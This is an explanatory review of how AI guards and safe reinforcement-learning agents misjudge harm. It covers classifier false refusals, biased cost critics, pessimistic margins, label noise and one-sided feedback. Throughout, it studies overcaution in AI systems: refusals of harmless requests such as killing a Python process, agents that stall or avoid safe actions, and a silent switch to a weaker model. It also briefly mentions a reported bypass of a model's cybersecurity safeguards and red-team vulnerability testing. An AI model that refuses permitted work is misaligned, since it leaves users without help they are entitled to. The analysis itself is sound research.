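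The errors were also concentrated among chemists, which the average does not show. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness, which suggests that many refusals were errors of estimation rather than policy. Training on examples of permitted content also improved robustness by over 40%.

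### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesigned system that refused 0.05% of production traffic during a month-long trial. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this as an 87% drop from the original system. That figure compares the share of traffic the new system flagged with the 0.38% increase in refusals measured for the old one, which covered a narrower range of weapons and guarded a different model.

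The paper has a better comparison, which includes a newer implementation of the 2025 design. It measures robustness by the number of serious vulnerabilities paid testers found per 1,000 attempts.

| System | Relative computing cost | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both sides | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
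| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

On these figures, the final system refuses about a third less often than the first (0.050% versus 0.073%), but more often than the two in between. Its clearest advantage is that it uses less compute. The differences in robustness are uncertain because the testers found only 13, two, five and one vulnerabilities in the four systems, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

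The researchers set most of the classifiers' thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This kept the false-positive rate the same, so a component that only moved the threshold would show no benefit in their tests.

Conversational context seems to have improved the estimates themselves. The 2025 output classifier evaluated only the reply, whereas its replacement, the "exchange classifier", evaluates the reply together with the user's request. Refusals and discovered vulnerabilities both fell by about half, and changing the threshold alone would not have reduced both. The replacement was also a larger model, so context may not explain all of the improvement.

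Giving a guard more context can also have the same effect as raising its threshold. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards that check robots' plans. Adding the robot's camera image to one guard's input reduced false alarms from 26.8% to 18.1% and raised the completion of safe tasks from 45% to 51%. The paper attributes both changes to a weaker safety signal, which also let more attacks through.

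The cascade in the third row of the table mainly saved computation. Its first stage has a low threshold and escalates about 10% of traffic, which users don't notice because escalation is not refusal. Compared with the exchange classifier, refusals and vulnerabilities stayed almost the same, while computation fell by a factor of 5.4. Much of that saving came from updated models and other engineering changes.

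The probe scores the conversation at every token, and a single flag blocks the rest of the reply, so long harmless replies risk being wrongly flagged, as long prompts did with one of the Gemini probes. The researchers made two changes to training to reduce this noise. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one stray high score would not flag a whole reply, and they focused the training penalty on the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. Each change lowered the success rate of attacks at the same false-positive rate, and the two together worked best. Averaging over much longer stretches made the results worse.

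The other reduction came from averaging the probe's log-odds with those of a separate classifier. On recorded attacks, this pair did substantially better than either alone, while pairing two separate classifiers helped only modestly. This fits the variance formula, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used for testing, which favours the combination, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

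In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then blocks about one in 110 of those exchanges based on a weighted average of the probe and classifier scores. The paper doesn't explain why this system refuses more than the earlier cascade. The probe may be partly responsible, because it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did in separate tests.

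## Cost estimates in safe reinforcement learning

A guard model judges one request from a user, but a reinforcement-learning agent usually chooses among many possible actions using estimates of their cost. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost tends to pick one whose cost it has underestimated, so random error makes it more dangerous instead of more cautious. Much of the overcaution in safe reinforcement learning comes from the margins that researchers add to prevent this.

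### Budgets and multipliers

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward and a cost. The next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while its expected total cost stays within a budget b:

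maximise E[Q_r] subject to E[Q_c] ≤ b

Q_r and Q_c are the discounted sums of future rewards and costs, which the agent estimates with its reward critic and cost critic.

Many methods then replace the budget with a penalty, using the same kind of Lagrange multiplier as *Safe RLHF*:

maximise E[Q_r] − λ(E[Q_c] − b)

The multiplier λ rises while the estimated cost is over the budget and falls, though never below zero, while the estimate is under it.

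Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that errors in the cost critic are more damaging than errors in the reward critic in primal-dual methods. Inaccurate reward estimates can still be useful if they rank the actions correctly, but the cost estimate itself has to be accurate because the method compares it with a fixed budget. If the true cost is 24, the budget is 25 and the critic's estimate is 27, the penalty weight λ rises when it should fall.

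A lasting error in the cost estimate also changes the true cost at which the agent settles, because the Lagrange multiplier stops changing when the estimated cost equals the budget. With a budget of 25, the agent settles at a true cost of 20 if the critic's estimates are always 5 too high, and at 30 if they are always 5 too low.

### Choosing the lowest estimate

Suppose ten actions have the same true cost, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten estimates is then about 1.5 too low on average. With two actions, it would be 0.56 too low, and with a hundred, 2.5. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, and the bias comes from picking the lowest. If ε is the error in each estimate, then

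E[min(Q_c + ε)] ≤ min Q_c

Anyone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, a general principle that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. For example, a city that awards a building project to the firm with the lowest of ten honest cost forecasts will usually pay more than that firm forecast.

The curse also affects an agent that uses cost estimates only to screen actions and then takes the most rewarding one that passes. Suppose the budget is 25, the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 5, and the agent has ten dangerous actions with a true cost of 30 and ten less rewarding, safe actions with a true cost of 20. Each dangerous action has a 16% chance of passing the screen, so there is an 82% chance that at least one passes and the agent takes a dangerous action. Each safe action has the same 16% chance of failing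 the screen, but the agent almost always has another safe one to choose from. A chatbot user with a single harmless question has no alternative if a guard overestimates the question's harm.

Underestimates also spread from one estimate to another. A cost critic learns partly from its own estimates, because its target for one step is the immediate cost plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Suppose each update understates the next step's cost by 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The errors then add up to 0.1 × 0.99/0.01, or 9.9, about 40% of a budget of 25.

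Wu and colleagues tested for this bias in a standard algorithm with a multiplier added. They compared its critic's cost estimates with the average costs over 100 test episodes on two simulated tasks. The critic severely underestimated costs, and the agent often exceeded its budget. The algorithm's estimates are less accurate because it learns off-policy, meaning from stored experience that earlier versions of the agent collected.

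Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found the same bias in two other established methods, constrained policy optimisation and PID Lagrangian. Across several environments, the critics' estimates were consistently below the true values, which the researchers calculated by averaging costs over 1,000 episodes. When the agent is over budget, each update moves it towards actions with lower estimated costs. This has a similar effect to taking the minimum over a list of actions, although neither method literally does that.

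Statisticians correct for the optimizer's curse by shrinking each estimate towards the average, by more when the estimate is noisier. This does not favour caution, because it raises low estimates and lowers high ones. If true costs average 20 with a standard deviation of 2, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 2, the best guess lies halfway between the estimate and the average, so an estimate of 14 becomes 17 and one of 26 becomes 23. If the assumptions about the averages and spreads are right, the corrected figure is unbiased however the agent makes its choice. Safe reinforcement learning mostly uses a different correction, which only raises cost estimates.

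### Adding a margin for uncertainty

Wu and colleagues trained several cost critics on the same data, starting each from different random weights. They then replaced the single cost estimate with an upper confidence bound, which is the critics' average plus k times the standard deviation σ of their estimates. (This k is a number of standard deviations, whereas the k in earlier sections was the ratio between the harms of two mistakes.) The agent must satisfy

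mean + kσ ≤ b

If the budget is 25, σ is 5 and k is 2, the agent can accept only plans with an average estimate of 15 or less. It must reject a plan with an average estimate of 20, even though that plan has an 84% chance of being within budget if σ describes the error correctly.

The choice of k is partly a value judgement. On the same assumption, a k of 2 allows a plan only if its chance of exceeding the budget is at most 2.3%. By the earlier formula for thresholds, this limit suits a developer who considers exceeding the budget about 43 times as bad as rejecting a plan that would have stayed within it. A k of 0.5 allows a chance of up to 31%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2. The margin also depends on σ, which reflects how uncertain the critics' cost estimates are. If σ fell from 5 to 1, the same k of 2 would allow plans with an average estimate of up to 23 instead of 15.

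A margin that is about right for the chosen action is too wide for most of the others. In the example with ten equal actions, the agent picks the action with the lowest estimate, which is 1.5σ too low. Adding a margin of 2σ (k = 2) makes that estimate about 0.5σ too high. The same margin makes the estimate for a typical action 2σ too high, because the agent did not pick that action for its low estimate.

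The disagreement between critics is also an imperfect measure of their error. Critics that learn from the same data can make the same mistake, which σ does not include. On one task where costs were rare, Wu and colleagues found that the upper bound, which is meant to overestimate costs, did not do so early in training.

### The reward lost to caution

Wu and colleagues tested different values of k. With no margin, the agent exceeded its budget much more often, and on two tasks it never settled on behaviour that stayed within the budget. Larger values of k generally lowered the cost, but values that were too large also reduced the reward.

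Their full method adds a second change, which reduces the critics' disagreement. It replaces the multiplier λ with

max(0, λ + a(estimated cost − b))

where a is a positive constant. An ordinary multiplier takes time to fall after the agent has returned to its budget, and in the meantime it keeps pushing costs down unnecessarily. If λ is 2, a is 0.2 and the estimated cost is 5 below the budget, the penalty weight drops to 1 immediately. The agent's behaviour becomes more stable, so it collects more data about the actions it actually takes, and the critics come to agree about them. With a k of only 0.5, this method exceeded the budget less often than the upper bound alone did with a much larger k. Better estimates therefore gave more safety than extra caution did.

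A test on a real advertising platform also suggests that a cautious critic need not reduce the reward. The agent bid for 47,244 advertisers, trying to maximise their payments while meeting each one's target for return on investment. In the fourth week, the cautious method missed 17.3% of the targets and brought in payments of 226 on a normalised scale. The best of four rival methods missed 19.5% and brought in 96. The methods differ in several ways, so the upper bound may not explain the gap.

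In Gao and colleagues' method, the agent stores the states in which it has incurred a cost and raises its cost estimates only for states that resemble them. A balancing factor reduces this increase when the estimates become too high compared with the costs of recent episodes. The method brought the average estimation error close to zero and greatly reduced budget violations, with rewards similar to or better than those of rival methods.

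When Gao and colleagues replaced this targeted margin with a constant, the agent earned less reward. A constant of 5 also led to more violations than a constant of 3, so a larger constant margin was not reliably safer. But these agents received exact costs from the simulator. Gao and colleagues warn that real cost signals may be noisy, and that the memory could then also fill with harmless states. They suggest storing a state only if its expected total cost is high.

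Bharadhwaj and colleagues train a critic to overestimate danger. The training objective raises the estimated risk of actions the agent would currently choose and lowers that of actions already in the agent's records. On simulated robot tasks, their method had up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures during training than earlier methods, with comparable or better rewards. One competing method, which used an ensemble of critics, also got close to zero failures eventually but took longer.

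In the experiments, lowering the permitted probability of failure made the robots fail less but learn their tasks more slowly. Some failures still occurred when the permitted probability was zero, mainly because the critic's estimates were inaccurate early in training.

### Pessimism without new data

The risk of overcaution is largest in offline reinforcement learning, because the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot try an action to find out its cost. Offline methods therefore often assign high costs to actions that the records do not cover, whether or not those actions are dangerous.

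*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares several offline methods on four simulated robots that had to move quickly without breaking a speed limit. The table shows three of the methods. CPQ penalises unfamiliar actions as well as unsafe ones, BCQ-Lag uses a multiplier, and DRCORL is the paper's own method. Rewards are scaled so that 0 matches the worst recorded episode and 1 matches the best. A cost above 1 is over the budget.

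| Robot | CPQ reward (cost) | BCQ-Lag reward (cost) | DRCORL reward (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −1.01 (0.00) | 0.99 (8.40) | 0.88 (0.89) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71 (14.7) | 1.06 (63.94) | 0.86 (0.00) |
| Hopper | 0.57 (0.00) | 0.81 (14.92) | 0.68 (0.79) |
| Walker2D | 0.08 (0.96) | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.74 (0.30) |

CPQ stayed within the budget for three of the four robots, but its reward for the ant was far below that of the worst recorded episode. DRCORL earned 0.88 for the ant within the same budget. For Walker2D, BCQ-Lag earned ten times as much reward as CPQ at a lower cost. This is close to a pure case of excessive caution, because other methods earned much more while staying within the same limit. For HalfCheetah, CPQ's cost was nearly 15 times the budget despite its pessimism.

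DRCORL is also pessimistic, using an upper confidence bound of the same form as Wu and colleagues' to decide whether the agent is within its budget. But it keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour, where its estimates should be more accurate, and it changes its objective gradually. When the estimated cost is well below the budget, it optimizes only for reward, and when the estimate is well above the budget, it only reduces cost. In between, it combines the two objectives and removes the part of each that works directly against the other. Guo and colleagues ran this comparison to support their own method and did not tune every competing method, so the gaps may be smaller with better tuning.

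Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, go further and apply pessimism to both critics. They generate artificial examples of unsafe and unfamiliar actions, then train the cost critic to give those examples a high cost on average and the reward critic to give them a low reward. A harmless action that is missing from the records can therefore receive both a high cost and a low reward. They warn that requiring complete certainty of safety at every step would make the agent so conservative that it might stop acting at all.

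An agent that can still explore might correct some of these overestimates, but only if it tries the actions it has learned to avoid.

### A planner that stopped short

In *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether noise in safety estimates causes overcaution. They built a planner that moves a point across a flat area. It samples many possible plans and checks each against a list of constraints in order of priority. Each constraint has a safety margin, the distance to the obstacle or boundary, which is negative if the plan breaks the constraint. The planner discards plans with a negative margin, uses the best of the rest to guide the next round of sampling, and repeats this ten times.

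The point had to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle or leaving a square workspace. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues ran six versions, each with five random seeds.

| Version | Closest approach to the goal | Smallest distance to the obstacle | Smallest distance to the boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.21 | −0.85 | 0.64 | Arrived, through the obstacle |
| Exact margins | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.85 | Arrived safely |
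| Learned margins | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.80 | Arrived safely |
| Margins learned on half the area | 3.31 | 0.61 | 0.71 | Never arrived |
| Exact margins plus noise | 3.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | Never arrived |
| Exact margins, wrong speed | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 | Arrived, with violations in three of five runs |

The noisy version added normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.35 to the exact margins. (The paper's notation could also mean a variance of 0.35, which would make the standard deviation 0.59.) The point stayed well away from the obstacle and the boundary but never got closer than 3.94 to the goal. The planner had found a safe route when the margins were exact, so the noise was enough to make it overcautious.

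The wrong-speed version had the opposite result. The margins were exact, but the planner's model of movement had an 80% error in speed. The planner chose routes that were safe according to its model, but the point hit the obstacle or left the workspace in three of five runs. An agent's harm estimate therefore depends on where it predicts an action will lead and how dangerous it judges that place to be. In this experiment, an error in the prediction was more dangerous than an error in the judgement.

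The noise result seems to contradict the optimizer's curse, since a planner that samples many plans should find some that look safer than they are. Part of the explanation is probably that a plan must be safe at every step. With eight steps at the same true distance from an obstacle and independent errors of 0.35, the smallest measured distance is on average 0.5 below the true one. Plans that pass near the obstacle therefore fail the safety check more often than plans that stay far away. Choosing the best of many plans favours underestimates of harm, but requiring each plan to pass many checks favours overestimates, so the direction of a planner's overall error depends on its design.

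Standing still was also safe in this environment. In a separate test without noise, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues gave the moving point momentum, so it could not stop at once. When it was too close to the obstacle and moving too fast to brake in time, it went through it. Stopping can itself be dangerous in other settings, such as driving on a motorway.

A planner can stall without any error. In another test with exact margins, the only way to the goal broke one of two constraints. A rival planner that puts constraints before progress kept to both and never reached the goal in 20 runs. It stalled because it followed its rules correctly, though an observer would have seen the same behaviour as in the noisy version. The search settings also mattered. With exact margins and a narrower range of sampled plans, the paper's planner reached the goal in only two of five runs with one order of priorities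 and in none with the other. Five runs at a single noise level show that noise can cause stalling, but not how often it does so elsewhere.

### From robots to language models

*Safe RLHF* applies the same constrained problem to a language model. The prompt is the state, the reply is the action, and a learned cost model replaces the cost critic. Each episode usually has only one step, so errors do not build up over time as they do in a robot's critic.

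Training still favours underestimates of harm because it makes replies with a high reward and a low estimated cost more likely, including harmful replies that the cost model has scored too low. A further limit keeps the assistant's replies close to those of an earlier version, which restricts how far training can move towards such errors.

Consistent overestimates of cost make harmless replies less likely, such as the suggestion to call a locksmith in Pandit and colleagues' example. They can also affect other topics, because the limit applies to the average cost. If the cost model scores a tenth of replies 2 points too high, the average rises by 0.2. The multiplier then grows until the assistant has lowered its average cost by the same amount, which it can do by refusing more.

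Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a statistical guarantee to this method. They call the result HC-RLHF. It splits the available prompts into two sets and trains the assistant on the first under the limit

mean cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

where τ is the permitted average cost, at most zero. It then tests the trained assistant on the second set. If an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit, the method returns the assistant. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe, and the developer may go back to an earlier model.

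The standard deviation in this formula measures how much the cost varies from reply to reply, whereas in Wu and colleagues' formula it measured how much several critics disagreed about the same action. The HC-RLHF margin therefore accounts for the limited number of replies tested, but not for mistakes in the cost model.

The value of K is

K = 4t/√B + 2t′/√n

Here B is the number of samples in each training batch, n is the number in the final test, and t and t′ are multipliers from Student's t distribution for the chosen confidence level. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 because they balanced safety and helpfulness well. Suppose B is 64, n is 4,000, the confidence level is 90% and costs have a standard deviation of 5. K is then about 0.69. If τ is zero, the average cost has to be below −3.4 during training, but only below −0.1 in the final test. In this example, nearly all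 of the extra caution comes from the small training batches.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that, with at least the chosen confidence, HC-RLHF does not return an assistant whose expected cost exceeds the limit, provided that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. HC-RLHF had no failures in 30 trials with a small model, where the guarantee allowed a 10% failure rate. In another test of five limits, with one training run each, HC-RLHF met all five, while *Safe RLHF* met only the three loosest.

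This extra caution did not make the assistant less helpful in the tests. GPT-4 compared how versions of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters replied to 100 new prompts. In the table, "starting model" means the model before either kind of safety training.

| Comparison | More helpful | Less helpful | More harmless | Less harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF against the starting model | 76% | 16% | 77% | 6% |
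| HC-RLHF against the starting model | 87% | 11% | 85% | 7% |
| HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF | 55% | 30% | 46% | 29% |

With only 100 prompts, the difference in harmlessness between the two safety methods could be due to chance, but the difference in helpfulness is less likely to be. A stricter limit on cost therefore does not have to reduce average helpfulness. The two methods also used different training constraints, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the margin.

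The main results include neither a refusal rate nor a test on harmless prompts that sound harmful. An assistant could be rated more helpful in most comparisons and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process. It is therefore unknown whether the high-confidence margin causes false refusals. Running a test such as XSTest on both models would help to find out.

### Errors in harm labels

A language model's cost estimates also inherit errors from the people who label its training data. Annotators compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the more harmful one. The standard Bradley-Terry model assumes that they choose reply A over reply B with probability

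1 / (1 + e^−(C_A − C_B))

where C_A and C_B are the costs of the two replies. If the costs differ by 2, annotators should choose the more harmful reply 88% of the time.

Suppose 20% of the labels are reversed at random. Annotators appear to choose the more harmful reply only 73% of the time, and a cost model that fits these labels learns a difference of about 1. A true difference of 8 shrinks even more, to about 1.4. Collecting more labels with the same error rate would not restore the original differences.

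This kind of noise can make training too permissive, because it shrinks the costs of the worst replies the most. Suppose a neutral reply has a cost of zero, 95% of the assistant's replies have a cost of −1, and 5% have a cost of 20. The average is 0.05, just over a limit of zero. If the 20% error rate affects every comparison with the neutral reply, the learned costs become about −0.57 and 1.39, and the average falls to −0.47, so the same replies now appear to be well within the limit.

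Comparisons also cannot determine which replies count as harmful, because adding 3 to every cost leaves all the differences, and so all the predicted choices, the same. *Safe RLHF* uses labels of safe or unsafe to set the boundary, but Chittepu and colleagues used only comparisons. Their preference data therefore doesn't determine what a cost of zero means, and if a model's costs all happened to be too high, the limit would be stricter than the developers intended.

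Safe or unsafe labels can also move the boundary if their errors mostly go one way. Suppose annotators label every harmful reply as unsafe but also label 20% of harmless ones as unsafe. If p is the probability that a reply is harmful, the probability of an unsafe label is 0.2 + 0.8p. This reaches one half when p is 0.375, so a cost model that fits these labels treats replies with a harm probability between 37.5% and 50% as unsafe. The stricter boundary is a policy if the annotators were told to label doubtful cases as unsafe, and an estimation error if they misread the replies. The cost model would learn the same boundary in both cases.

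## Why overestimates of harm go uncorrected

An agent that underestimates the harm of an action takes the action, observes the harm and can correct the estimate. If it overestimates the harm, it avoids the action and gets no new data about it. Errors that start out balanced therefore end up mostly on the side of caution, even though nobody has chosen a stricter policy.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has many harmless actions with a true harm of 0 and many harmful ones with a true harm of 1. Its first estimate for each action has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and it avoids any action with an estimate above 0.5. Each time it takes an action, it observes the harm with a new error drawn from the same distribution. Its estimate for that action then becomes the average of the first estimate and all its observations of the action so far.

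The agent avoids 31% of the harmless actions at once. Their estimates average 1.14 and stay there, because the agent never tries them. It tries the other 69%, and most of these estimates move towards zero. But a misleading first trial pushes another 7% of the harmless actions over the threshold, and later trials push more. By a standard result on random walks, the share that the agent never comes to avoid is

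exp(−Σ (1/n) [1 − Φ(√n/2)]) = 0.53

where the sum runs over every number of observations n from 1 upwards. The agent therefore ends up avoiding 47% of its harmless actions for good.

It also starts by taking 31% of the harmful actions. Repeated trials bring its harm estimates for those actions towards 1, so it eventually stops taking each of them, after about three trials on average.

| | First estimate | In the end, with feedback only on actions taken | In the end, with feedback on every action |
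|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions the agent avoids | 31% | 47% | 0% |
| Harmful actions the agent takes | 31% | 0% | 0% |

Halving the size of the errors would reduce the share of harmless actions the agent ends up avoiding from 47% to 20%. More experience would not reduce that share.

### The hot stove effect

Researchers who study human learning call this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark, which Fujikawa retells, that after jumping on a hot stove, a cat will never jump on any stove again, even a cold one.

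Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that learners who repeat whatever has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones. An organisation can therefore seem risk-averse when it has only learned from its own results. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but also makes learners more likely to persist with bad options.

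A learner can overestimate an option's harm even if it only tries the option less often after bad results. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example with payoffs, in which a learner draws two payoffs from an option whose true average is zero. It draws ten more if the first two average above zero, but only one more otherwise. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the learner's final estimate is 0.14 too low on average, and 59% of final estimates are negative. Ten new results dilute a first average of +1 to about 0.17 on average, while one new result dilutes a first average of −1 only to about −0.67. When the learner estimates harm instead of payoff, the same process makes its estimates too high on average. A system that tries suspicious actions less often, without banning them, would have this bias.

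Taking the amount of evidence into account removes only part of the problem. Denrell proves that the errors of Bayesian learners, who do this, cancel out on average. But when payoffs are normally distributed, more than half of these learners still end up rating the option below the average for its kind, while a minority overrate it by a larger margin.

Experiments on people partly support the effect. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, gave participants two identical options and early evidence that one was better. When the aim was to avoid something unpleasant, participants' choices showed signs of a lasting bias. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* compares how people adapt when an option improves and when one gets worse. People who saw only the results of their own choices later chose the best option 44% of the time after an improvement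 and 67% after a decline. For people who saw the results of both options, the figures were 52% and 64%. The gap was still about half as large, so missing feedback can't be the whole explanation.

### Apple tasting and selective labels

Computer scientists study the same problem as "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes the example behind the name, in which someone at a packing plant learns to recognise rotten apples by sight but can check an apple only by tasting it. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long defined the general model in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, where the learner accepts or rejects each case and gets feedback only on the cases it accepts. For a guard model, accepting a case means letting a request through.

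One-sided feedback makes learning slower but not always impossible. *Apple Tasting* (2023) counts a set of rules as learnable if the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best rule in the set grows more slowly than the number of cases. If one of the rules is always right, the expected number of mistakes over T cases stays below a fixed limit, grows like √T or grows like T. With feedback on every case, mistakes on the √T problems would also stay below a fixed limit. The learner makes up for the missing feedback by accepting some cases that it has reason to doubt. Nearly all the early algorithms chose these cases partly at random, but *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives one that uses no randomness.

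Statisticians call such data selectively labelled. In the standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge grants bail. Selective labelling makes both learning and evaluation difficult. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions of the system it is meant to improve. A guard's logs can show how many of the requests it allowed turned out to be harmful, but not how many of the requests it blocked were harmless, which is also needed to calculate its false-positive rate.

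Retraining on accepted cases can make the initial error worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that can be applied to lending. Every applicant would repay, but 90% belong to one group and 10% to another, and the lender's very simple model can raise its score for one group only by lowering its score for the other. If the model starts out slightly favouring the smaller group, the lender lends only to that group. Those borrowers all repay, so retraining raises the model's score for them and lowers it for the larger group. With its single parameter capped at 5, the model would eventually estimate the larger group's chance of repaying at 0.7%. A more flexible model might avoid this mistake, but it would still have no data on whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

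Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, prove a related result for rules that accept everyone above a threshold. If the starting rule wrongly excludes some group, a new rule that performs best on the accepted cases can still be worse than the true best rule. They recommend giving every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance.

### A safety experiment with a small memory

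One experiment in safe reinforcement learning may be an example of this loop. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) trained simulated robots and cars to learn which situations were unsafe. After each round, an evaluator labelled stretches of behaviour as safe or unsafe. A classifier learned costs from the labels, and the agent then trained to earn rewards while limiting those costs.

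Chirra and colleagues tested the effect of the size of the buffer that stored the labels. With a buffer of 100,000 steps, enough for about two rounds of data, the agents became overly conservative. The researchers hypothesize that two effects interact to cause this. First, when the buffer discards old labels, the classifier forgets them and makes errors about which regions are dangerous. Second, if it overestimates the danger of a region, the agent stops going there and collects no labels that would correct the mistake. The agent would still visit a region whose danger was underestimated, and the labels it collected there would correct the estimate.

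The ablation can't confirm this, because a small buffer would cause forgetting with or without the loop. The sampling method may also have contributed. It requests labels only for behaviour with enough states that are new to the evaluator, so it may not replace labels that the buffer has discarded. A better test would keep the buffer small and sometimes start the agent in regions it has learned to avoid. If the caution then disappeared, the loop would be the likely cause.

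The same paper describes a separate source of overestimation, which more exploration wouldn't necessarily fix. The evaluator marks a whole stretch as unsafe if any moment in it is unsafe, so the classifier labels a safe state unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones. In one environment, Chirra and colleagues compensated by raising the cost limit, which improved performance. But their safety guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the bias, and they can't measure the bias in advance.

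### What a blocked request reveals

Assistants have a milder version of the problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the fields with selective labels, and a guard that blocks requests is similar. But a developer may still have the text of a blocked request, whereas a court can never observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned. A reviewer can easily see that a question about killing a Python process is harmless. It is harder to judge a request when the harm depends on the sender's intent, as with a request to find flaws in code. Developers don't always learn whether allowed requests led to harm either, since someone who misuses an answer is unlikely to report it.

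A reported miss can make a safeguard stricter. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic had found that several less capable models could produce the same results as the technique. It then opened a programme for researchers to submit further bypasses and announced a team to monitor reports around the clock. Users can appeal, but the form on Anthropic's appeals page is for people whose accounts the company has banned.

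Users can't report a false block that they don't notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 silently switched to a less capable model for some requests about advanced AI development. A 319-page safety document disclosed the practice, and Anthropic promised more transparency after a backlash. Other users may leave rather than report a block. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards.

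Developers do correct false blocks. Two months after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic released a narrower classifier, which it built by rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic had also made the original classifier broad on purpose. It is therefore a plausible inference, but still an inference, that one-sided feedback makes assistants' guards stricter over time. Testing it would require measuring false-positive rates across several generations of a guard, each trained on data that the previous one had filtered.

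### What the remedies cost

Auditing a random sample of blocked requests is the safest remedy, because reviewers can label a request without answering it. A sample of 400 is enough to estimate what share of them were blocked wrongly, to within about five percentage points. If reviewers read 1% of blocked requests, developers can add those requests to the training data with a weight of 100 each, so that they also represent the blocked requests nobody read.

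Audits take staff time, and reviewers make mistakes too. Audits can also conflict with privacy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system that keeps business customers' data in cloud storage only the customers control, which would limit what Anthropic could audit.

An audit is also hard to interpret when a miss could be catastrophic. One guard in the earlier noise example blocked about 1,100 requests for every harmful one, which was justified if a miss was 100,000 times as bad as a false refusal. A sample of 400 of its blocks would probably contain no harmful requests. Reviewers might conclude that the guard was useless, even though its behavior matched the developer's priorities.

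Developers can also run a new classifier silently beside the old one and compare their decisions. This takes computing power but adds no risk, and reviewers can concentrate on the cases where the two disagree. The comparison doesn't show which classifier is right, and if the new one was trained on data the old one filtered, they may share the same mistakes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers to recover missing information, because one may accept a case that another would reject. That method doesn't work with a silent classifier, which never lets anything through, because it requires each decision-maker to act on its own cases.

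User appeals take little effort to collect and add context that the original request lacked, but some blocked users are more likely to appeal than others. Suppose 5% of the harmless users blocked by the guard in the noise example appeal, and every blocked attacker does. About one appeal in 56 would come from an attacker, compared with one block in 1,100. Granting appeals automatically would let all of those attackers through, so someone has to check each appeal or verify who sent it.

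Exploration means letting through some requests that the guard would normally block. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses an apple-tasting algorithm called STAP, which randomly tastes some of the apples it would otherwise have left alone. In that setting, tasting only means asking an expert a question. For a guard that catches 99% of harmful requests, randomly releasing 1% of blocks would nearly double the share it misses, from 1% to 1.99%. With the noise example's figures, the expected harm from each release equals that of about 91 false refusals. The release prevents one false refusal immediately, so what the developer learns from it would have to prevent about 90 more to make up for that harm.

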